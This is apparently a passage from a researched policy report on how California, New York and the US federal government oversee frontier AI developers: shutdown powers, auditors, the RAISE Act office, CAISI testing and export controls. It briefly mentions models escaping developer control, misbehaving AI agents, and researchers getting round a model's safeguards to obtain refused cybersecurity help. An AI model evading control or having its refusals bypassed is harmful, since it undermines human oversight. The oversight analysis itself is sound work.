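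Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

The most drastic proposal, an emergency shutdown power, would let officials order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger passed. Developers would have to show in advance that they could shut their models down.

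It is less clear who would hold these powers. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which summarises the report, assigns the standards and the shutdown order to "the state" without naming an office. Neither it nor the accounts by CalMatters and UA.News mention a new regulator. The only office they name for a job is OES, which would investigate after a shutdown, look for lessons and update its safety guidance. The Government Operations Agency is the obvious candidate to license auditors because it will already be approving them. Ordering a company to switch off its main product would be a much larger step for the agency, which currently has no power over developers.

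The recommendations are not binding, so the Legislature, which returns on 7 December, would have to settle this. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, but the part of his statement that CalMatters quoted does not mention audits.

### The problem of paid auditors

An auditor who depends on developers for work has a reason to please them. Few companies build frontier models, so an auditor may have only a few possible clients. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them.

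Even when no fee is at stake, a developer can put this pressure on an auditor by refusing access. Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that outside testing needs data and computing power that private companies largely control. She also wrote that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which leaves few experts for anyone else to hire.

SB 813 bans payment by results, which addresses the most direct financial incentive for auditors to be lenient. But an auditor with a fixed fee can still worry that it will lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The agency could withdraw approval from a lenient auditor, but the yearly reports it receives will not show what the auditor overlooked. Tips from insiders may be more useful, and AB 1405 forbids registered auditors to retaliate against employees for specified whistleblowing.

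Illinois relies more on disclosure. The lead auditor must sign the report and list any conflicts of interest, and the Attorney General can read all of it. This should discourage careless work, but the developer still picks the auditor.

Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, proposed paying evaluators from government money or a common fund so that they would not depend financially on any one developer. It also proposed that evaluators publish their own reviews, including any disagreement with the developer's estimate of the risk.

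The November report goes further by recommending that California consider having state officials assign auditors to developers. This would stop developers from punishing a critical auditor by hiring another. It is the most convincing answer to the objection, but it has two drawbacks. Officials would need to know which auditors were competent, and auditors would have a new reason to please the officials. The report also proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute. The surcharge would make audits more expensive, so it would work badly unless audits were compulsory.

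### Who controls the Government Operations Agency

The Governor chooses the agency's secretary, currently Nick Maduros, and can dismiss him at will. Becerra will be governor by the time the criteria for expert auditors are due in May, so he can choose who approves them.

SB 813 sets no fee for expert auditors, so the state's General Fund would probably pay for that part of the work. Registration fees under AB 1405 go into a special fund, but the agency can spend them only after the Legislature appropriates them. The agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and had to split $5 million equally, each would owe $100,000 a year, which could keep out small non-profits.

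AB 1405 lets the agency make binding regulations for auditors, but neither law lets it make rules for developers. The legal status of the agency's criteria under SB 813 is less certain. The Chamber complained that the bill did not make clear whether the commission's standards had to go through California's formal rule-making procedure, and the enacted law does not mention that procedure for the agency's criteria either. An applicant the agency rejected might argue that the criteria were an underground regulation, meaning a rule issued without the required procedure.

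Its power to punish is also limited to auditors, so it cannot fine a developer. It can suspend or end an expert auditor's approval and remove a registered auditor from the register, but it has to refer a case elsewhere for any further penalty.

The Governor can overrule the agency, the Office of Administrative Law can reject its regulations, courts can strike them down, and the Legislature can rewrite both laws.

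## New York's AI office inside its financial regulator

New York's frontier AI law gives developers nearly the same duties as SB 53, but it assigns most of the state's work to one new office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office can write binding regulations on a range of matters and make developers pay its costs. Its power to punish is much weaker, because only the Attorney General can seek penalties for breaches of the safety duties. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for faults in the company's registration.

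The law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### How the office got into the law

The version of the RAISE Act the Legislature passed in June 2025 did not create an office. It would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours to the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Both would have had access to developers' unredacted safety protocols, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation of the safety duties, under the text in Counsel Stack's *New York Statutes* (2026).

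Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also promised there to create a new office to receive developers' reports, according to the same law firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026 and finished passing them on 11 March. Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, which also gives the legislative dates.

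Hochul's complaint about specificity is a likelier reason for the new office than alignment with California's law, since an office that can write regulations can fill in details that the statute leaves out. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* presents the office as part of an effort to align the two laws. Alignment explains the definitions, which now match SB 53's, but the amendments moved New York further from California on incident reports. California sends these to an emergency-management office, and New York's 2025 text had already given the job of receiving them partly to the equivalent division.

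The amendments also reduced the state's powers. They lowered the maximum penalty for a first violation to $1 million and removed any official's express right to see unredacted safety documents. They also narrowed the range of incidents that companies must report. The 2025 version included events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so the imaginary company whose model weights were stolen would probably have had to report the theft, but it probably would not have to under the final text or SB 53.

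### A broader mission than the statute

The act refers only to "the office". Hochul gave it a name in her State of the State address on 13 January 2026, when she proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). She described it as the "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance", according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). It would coordinate the state's work on social media, chatbots and algorithmic pricing as well as frontier AI. Tech:NYC (2026), an industry group, welcomed the proposal as a source of clear and consistent rules.

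So far the larger mission is mostly a plan. A July announcement from the Governor, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, said DIGIT would focus first on the RAISE Act. The act requires DFS to have an office only for carrying out that law, so a later governor could drop the DIGIT name and the work on social media, but would need the Legislature's help to abolish the AI office.

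### Registration

Under the final text, published by the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the office's costs. California has no equivalent requirement, so its officials must work out for themselves which companies SB 53 covers.

The statement resembles the forms that financial companies file with their supervisors. It must contain:

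- every name under which the developer does business;
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices;
- its major owners;
- three people whom officials can contact.

A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only those who own at least 50%, and many public companies have no such owner. A developer that goes public could therefore disclose much less about its owners than before.

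The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details.

The act forbids companies to operate without registering, but registration is not a licence. Companies do not have to pass a safety test under the act to register, and the act does not expressly let the office refuse a complete statement because it thinks a model is dangerous.

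### Who pays for the office

DFS will divide the office's costs among large frontier developers "in pro rata shares". The costs include indirect costs, which could cover expenses such as office space and shared computer systems. The act does not state what the shares should be proportional to. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and six companies register. If DFS divided the costs equally, each company would pay $1 million. If it divided them by revenue, a company with half of the group's total revenue would pay $3 million, and one with 2% would pay $120,000.

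Because DIGIT can draw on assessments from developers, it faces less competition for tax money than California's departments do. But the assessments can pay only for administering the RAISE Act, so DIGIT would need other money for its work on social media or chatbots. Smaller frontier developers do not have to register or pay assessments.

### Two reporting channels

The office must run a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. It must also run a confidential channel for large developers to submit their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

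New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If engineers learn enough at 9 a.m. on a Friday, the report is due at 9 a.m. on Monday, even if the company's lawyers are still deciding whether the event counts as an incident. The developer can file an amended report once it knows more.

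New York's law, like SB 53, sets a 24-hour deadline for warning the police or another suitable authority of an imminent danger. This notice does not replace the 72-hour report, according to DFS's website as cited in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

The shorter deadline will speed up only the reports that developers have to make. New York copied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which probably excludes most of the recent cases of misbehaving AI agents.

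Developers must submit summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter. DFS wants them within 30 days of the quarter's end, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so the summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April. A developer can ask for a different schedule, but the office has to agree to it, which isn't required in California.

As in California, the office must review developers' incident reports, and the public records law covers neither these reports nor the risk summaries. The office can forward both to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

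Like California, New York can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own. But developers that use this option must send the office a copy of each federal incident report when they file it, which California does not require.

Every year from 1 January 2028, the office must send the Governor and legislative leaders a report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, its observations on frontier model safety, and any changes it recommends to the act. The Governor's office has promised that the report will be public, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

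### Binding regulations

The office's broadest power is to make rules, which the act grants in only two sentences (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026). The first lets the office adopt "rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed", which it could use to specify, for example, how much detail an incident report must contain.

The second sentence lets the office "consider" additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It suggests asking for information after an incident and having developers send their safety frameworks to the office. Requiring developers to send their frameworks might restore some of the access to unredacted documents that the amendments removed. Developers could object that the office may only consider such requirements, not impose them. The heading "rulemaking authority" makes it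 more natural to read the sentence as allowing the office to impose them, but the wording leaves room for a lawsuit.

The office cannot change who the law covers, because the compute and revenue thresholds are in the statute. It can only recommend new ones in its annual report. California's Frontier Model Division, by contrast, would have been able to reset the compute threshold but only to give advice about safety practices. The RAISE Act also contains no general duty to make models safe that the office could turn into detailed technical rules, so a regulation that banned the release of models with certain abilities would probably exceed the office's power to implement the act.

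### Who can punish what

Published summaries disagree about the office's power to impose penalties. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* wrongly says the Department of Financial Services can impose the $1 million and $3 million penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's enforcement authority "broad", which is true of its rule-making but overstates its other powers. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* correctly divides enforcement between the office and the Attorney General.

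The statute lists the office's penalties in one section, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), and the Attorney General's in another, *Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026).

| What the company does wrong | Who can act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to file its disclosure statement, or to correct false information in it | The office, after notice and a hearing | $1,000 a day |
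| Fails to pay its share of the office's costs on time | The office, after notice and a hearing | An amount equal to what it owes |
| Fails to publish or send a required document | Attorney General, in court | Up to $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for each later one |
| Fails to report a critical safety incident | Attorney General, in court | Same |
| Makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework | Attorney General, in court | Same |
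| Breaks its own safety framework | Attorney General, in court | Same |

A company would have to stay unregistered for 1,000 days, or almost three years, before the office's daily fines reached $1 million. The Attorney General might be able to act sooner, because the office's penalties come "in addition to" any others under the act, and a disclosure statement is arguably a document the company has to send. When New York opened registration in November, a spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that failed to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

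Other breaches may have no penalty. As under SB 53, a smaller frontier developer that hid a reportable incident would break the act without risking a fine. It is also unclear what penalty a large developer would face for breaking one of the office's regulations. The Attorney General could probably sue if the developer failed to produce a document that the regulation required, but the act provides no obvious penalty for breaking other kinds of requirements, such as a particular way of keeping records.

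Private citizens cannot sue over violations of the act. But the act leaves other laws in force, so the Attorney General could bring a broader case under those laws, as California's Attorney General did against OpenAI.

### Why a financial regulator

When Hochul signed the act, state officials said that DFS had experience regulating complex, high-risk industries, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). In a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Kaitlin Asrow, then acting superintendent of DFS, pointed to the department's rules on how financial companies use AI. The law firm Jones Walker contrasted the choice of DFS with California's emergency-services office and noted DFS's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement.

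Cybersecurity is the best argument for placing the office in DFS. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and DFS already has staff who can recognise a weak security programme. The department also has experience collecting confidential filings from large companies, a routine that a new agency would have had to build from nothing.

The financial regulator's experience with AI is little help with the risks the RAISE Act covers. Financial supervisors mostly check whether companies use AI responsibly with their customers, for example when insurers set prices. The Act is about whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon.

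DFS's reputation may not carry over to AI developers either. Financial supervisors can usually inspect a company's records, and DFS can impose large penalties on the companies it supervises. The RAISE Act does not give the office the right to inspect a developer or fine it for poor security, so developers have less reason to fear DFS under this law than banks do under banking law.

A column in the New York Law Journal (2025) similarly found the arrangement weak, observing that DFS's authority over developers was narrower than the bill's sponsors had hoped and calling the financial stakes modest. This criticism concerns the office's powers, which would have been just as limited in another department. The main objection to DFS in particular is its lack of experience with catastrophic risks from AI.

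New York has tried to get that expertise from universities. On 10 November 2026, Hochul opened the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a state university. According to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026), the centre is to bring together 80 experts, evaluate advanced systems independently, and use the computers of Empire AI, a research consortium with about $500 million in public and private funding. Its interim directors are the computer scientists Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University. The centre will also help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

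This should let DIGIT ask better questions than its own staff could. But the act does not give the centre the right to test a company's models before release, so it may have to rely on developers' cooperation or study models already available. The office must also restrict the internal risk summaries to people authorised to know about them. It would have to decide whether these include university researchers, some of whom might also work with the companies concerned.

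### Preparing for January 2027

After signing the act, Hochul had DFS start preparing for it with the state's information technology office and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The division is therefore still involved in the preparations, although the amendments ended its statutory role in receiving incident reports.

DIGIT got its first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, just over three months before the law takes effect. Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director to oversee the act's rollout (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The announcement did not name a director. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and used to run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. That background suits an office whose first job is to collect and check filings. DFS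 employees with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and the Governor's office said more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months.

The registration portal opened on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. DFS has also published instructions on deadlines and filings. National Law Review's compliance guide, written after 17 November, describes these preparations but no draft regulations. New York agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it, so developers will probably have only the statute and DFS's instructions to follow at the start of the year.

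Attorney General Letitia James has been preparing separately. In September her office publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. The portal is particularly useful because the RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower protections of its own. On 17 November she announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate possible harms. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) describes the unit as also having a role in developing policy.

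New York will have two specialised teams, one at DFS with the companies' reports and one under James with the power to sue. The DFS office must consider forwarding reports to James, which gives her a slightly better chance of seeing them than California's attorney general has, but it can still decide not to send them.

A proposed second RAISE Act would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, require audits by state-licensed auditors, and possibly limit the computing power that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Hochul has said the state could also look into an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems.

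### The federal threat

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. States that do not comply risk losing federal broadband money, according to Government Technology.

In September, a White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. New York's use of California's definitions reduces this problem, because a company can write one safety framework for both states. The complaint still has some merit because the reporting deadlines differ and New York has its own registration rules, though a company could meet both deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours.

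Neither Spangler's article nor National Law Review's November guide reports a lawsuit against the act. The executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration would have to persuade a court to strike down the act or get Congress to override it. If a court struck down only one part, such as the registration requirement, a severability clause is meant to keep the rest in force.

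### Who controls the office

The act does not specify who appoints or removes the head of the office. It only requires the office to report to the superintendent of financial services, whom the Governor appoints with the Senate's consent and can remove. Governor Hochul announced the deputy director herself. The act gives Gilman and his colleagues no protection against a governor who wants a more lenient office.

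Large frontier developers pay for the office through DFS's assessments, although the Legislature would normally have to authorise the spending. The office can make binding rules to implement the act, but it can punish companies only for registration violations and unpaid assessments. It depends on the separately elected Attorney General to act on anything more serious, and the Attorney General can decline to sue.

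Within the department, the superintendent can overrule the office, and the Governor can press the superintendent to do so. Courts can strike down the office's regulations or set aside its fines. The Legislature can rewrite the act, and Congress could replace much of it with a federal law.

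## The US Commerce Department and the proposals for a federal AI regulator

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, so no federal official has duties like those California and New York have given their departments. The Commerce Department has filled part of the gap with existing powers. It tests models when developers agree, and in June 2026 it used export controls, which normally restrict sales to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Developers complained that officials were improvising. Within weeks the White House was considering a new AI regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets.

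### A testing centre without a statute

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the department's *Super Intelligence* (2026). As a result, CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

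Developers let CAISI test their models before release under voluntary agreements. CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets evaluators see what a model could do for someone who got past its usual refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

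CAISI cannot compel a developer to take part, delay a release or order a company to fix problems that the tests find. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant CAISI access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. Two of the three authors are former senior AI officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST.

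CAISI is also supposed to promote the industry it tests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its duties evaluating cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISI therefore has some reason to keep quiet about an American model's failings.

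CAISI's budget is small. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on a grants website, puts it at $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in the previous two years. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

In April the administration dropped its plan to appoint a former Anthropic researcher as director of CAISI and chose Chris Fall instead. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily.

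In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd then wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He asked them to let CAISI publish where possible and praised its public findings on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's website now lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so any ban either had exceptions or did not last.

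By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information, says they would answer to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. Congress had no say in any of these changes because it had never written CAISI into law.

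### The voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed officials to design a voluntary system for reviewing "covered frontier models" before release. Commerce had only a minor role. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, had to lead the work and consult Commerce through NIST.

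The order describes a process with several steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as covered.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that standard.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
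4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The standard is narrower than those in state laws. California and New York use training compute, which covers large models regardless of their dangers, but the NSA's test measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was good at helping design a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking might not be covered.

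The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one anyway unless an existing or new statute allowed it. Developers can therefore decline to take part without breaking the law.

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. The administration finished it in early August but decided not to publish it. Companies can submit closed models, whose weights they do not release, for review under agreed security terms, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework expressly does not restrict open models after their release. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the details are known only to participating companies, which include Anthropic,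 OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia.

Some secrecy is easy to defend, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train models to pass it and show attackers what officials fear. But in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) notes that export rules have long combined secret assessments with public thresholds. Companies selling encryption software, for example, could look up the key length that made it subject to export controls. She suggests officials could likewise publish a threshold for AI review and keep the tests classified.

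### How Commerce took two models off the market

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department can send such a letter without first proposing it publicly or taking comments. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give access to its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

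Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The rule concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including American users.

The government acted after reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same tasks and that people defending computer systems routinely did them. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An unnamed senior White House official told Politico that officials had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only as "a last resort".

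Both accounts could be true. Officials may have failed to get the cooperation they wanted, even if the danger was no greater than with other models. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders cannot tell whether the shutdown prevented any harm.

The letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

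Mayer Brown considered the use of both powers novel. Commerce had previously tried to control model weights but had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. It had also concluded, in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely through the cloud was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

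The department began to ease the controls on 26 June, when it let approved organisations use Mythos 5, as well as the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. In its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

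In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter lifting the controls. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations. A regulator might reasonably attach such conditions to a licence, but the two sides negotiated these privately, and the next developer cannot use them as a guide.

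### Is it a licensing system?

The government treated OpenAI more gently. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these events add up to "de facto" licensing. He concedes that no single step amounts to a licence. But the government had shown that it could take a model off the market. OpenAI, the next company to launch one, asked the government first, and it had good reason to treat a government request as an order.

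Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal affairs site Lawfare, that the framework's secrecy leaves it unclear which models are covered, who may read the framework and whether a company can still share models with foreign governments. The last question could matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests frontier models.

Conner's left-leaning think tank often criticises Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation made the same charge. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, described an involuntary preapproval regime behind a voluntary programme.

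The administration can answer that its framework is voluntary. The order's ban on licensing applies only to its section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic, so the letter of 12 June did not formally contradict the order of 2 June. Officials could also note that they lifted the controls in less than three weeks.

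"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of June and July, when two leading developers could not offer their best models to the public until officials agreed. Whether the system still works that way is less clear, because the evidence is mainly two launches that came before the framework was finished. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which could mean they are motivated by courtesy, fear or something in between.

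A formal licence would in some respects give developers more protection, because they could read the standard in advance, know when to expect a decision and appeal against a refusal. Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. His main fear is favouritism. He suggests that under the present arrangement officials could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other.

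Another weakness, according to the Atlantic Council's article, is that federal departments have dealt with the same company in conflicting ways. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk while Commerce had an agreement to test Anthropic's models, and no agency was responsible for settling on one policy.

### Promises and a task force

In the autumn the White House tried to get more from voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and several technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The signatories included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Companies are to keep internal monitoring teams, pay for independent outside assessments and set up independent board committees to receive the results, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super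 Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The arrangement resembles Illinois's compulsory audits, except that no public body can enforce it.

Days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to assess the risks, examine existing laws and recommend what the government should do. Clayton had argued that consumer-protection law, product-liability law, the Justice Department and other agencies could already deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

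That is the usual argument for relying on existing departments, and it is strongest after something has gone wrong. A court can award damages to a hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack, but none of the laws Clayton mentioned clearly requires a developer to let officials test a model before anyone gets hurt. Clayton has no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but he chaired the SEC during Trump's first term, so he knows the agency that would supervise the proposed AI watchdog.

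### What Congress and the industry have proposed

Proposals for a permanent federal body differ most in where they would put it and whether it could stop a release.

| Proposal | Place in government | Main powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | New independent body | License and audit developers | Never became law |
| AI Safety Review Office, December 2024 | New office inside Commerce | Ensure evaluation of the most advanced models before release | Bill expired in January 2025 |
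| Administration's watchdog plan, July 2026 | Industry-style regulator under the SEC | Vet models for safety; details undecided | Still under consideration in September |
| Hassabis's standards body, July 2026 | Industry-funded body under federal supervision | Test models before release | Proposal only |
| Barrett's bill, October 2026 | Cabinet-level office in the White House | Advise the President and coordinate agencies | Introduced on 9 October |
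| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Federal government | Require outside tests and block risky training | Proposal only |

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the most traditional regulator. Their one-page framework would have required developers to get a licence for advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and for AI used in risky settings, such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, a developer would have needed programmes for testing models and reporting incidents. The framework also called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff. The framework was a plan for legislation and did not include a budget or detailed procedure.

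The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have kept oversight of frontier AI in the Commerce Department. Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties introduced it on 19 December 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office led by a new under secretary chosen by the White House. The office would have dealt with developers, large data centres and companies that rent out computing power, and focused mainly on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats.

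Romney's group modeled its evaluations before release on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several agencies review foreign investments for national security risks. A similar AI office could have drawn on other departments' knowledge while still giving developers one place to go. The senators expected the office to work closely with the AI Safety Institute, which would have given the institute's tests a legal purpose. They introduced the bill two weeks before that Congress ended and called it a starting point for discussion.

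Representative Tom Barrett's bill would instead create an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Threats to coordinate federal policy, according to a later MeriTalk report. Its head would need Senate confirmation, sit in the Cabinet and testify regularly to Congress. Five deputies, also confirmed by the Senate, would handle national security, the workforce, the private sector, and relations with other countries and with other levels of government.

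Barrett modelled the proposed office on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates spy agencies while each continues its own work. The proposed office might have prevented the Pentagon and Commerce from treating Anthropic so differently. But MeriTalk mentions no power to test models, license developers or impose fines. Unless Congress passes the bill before early January, Barrett will have to reintroduce it.

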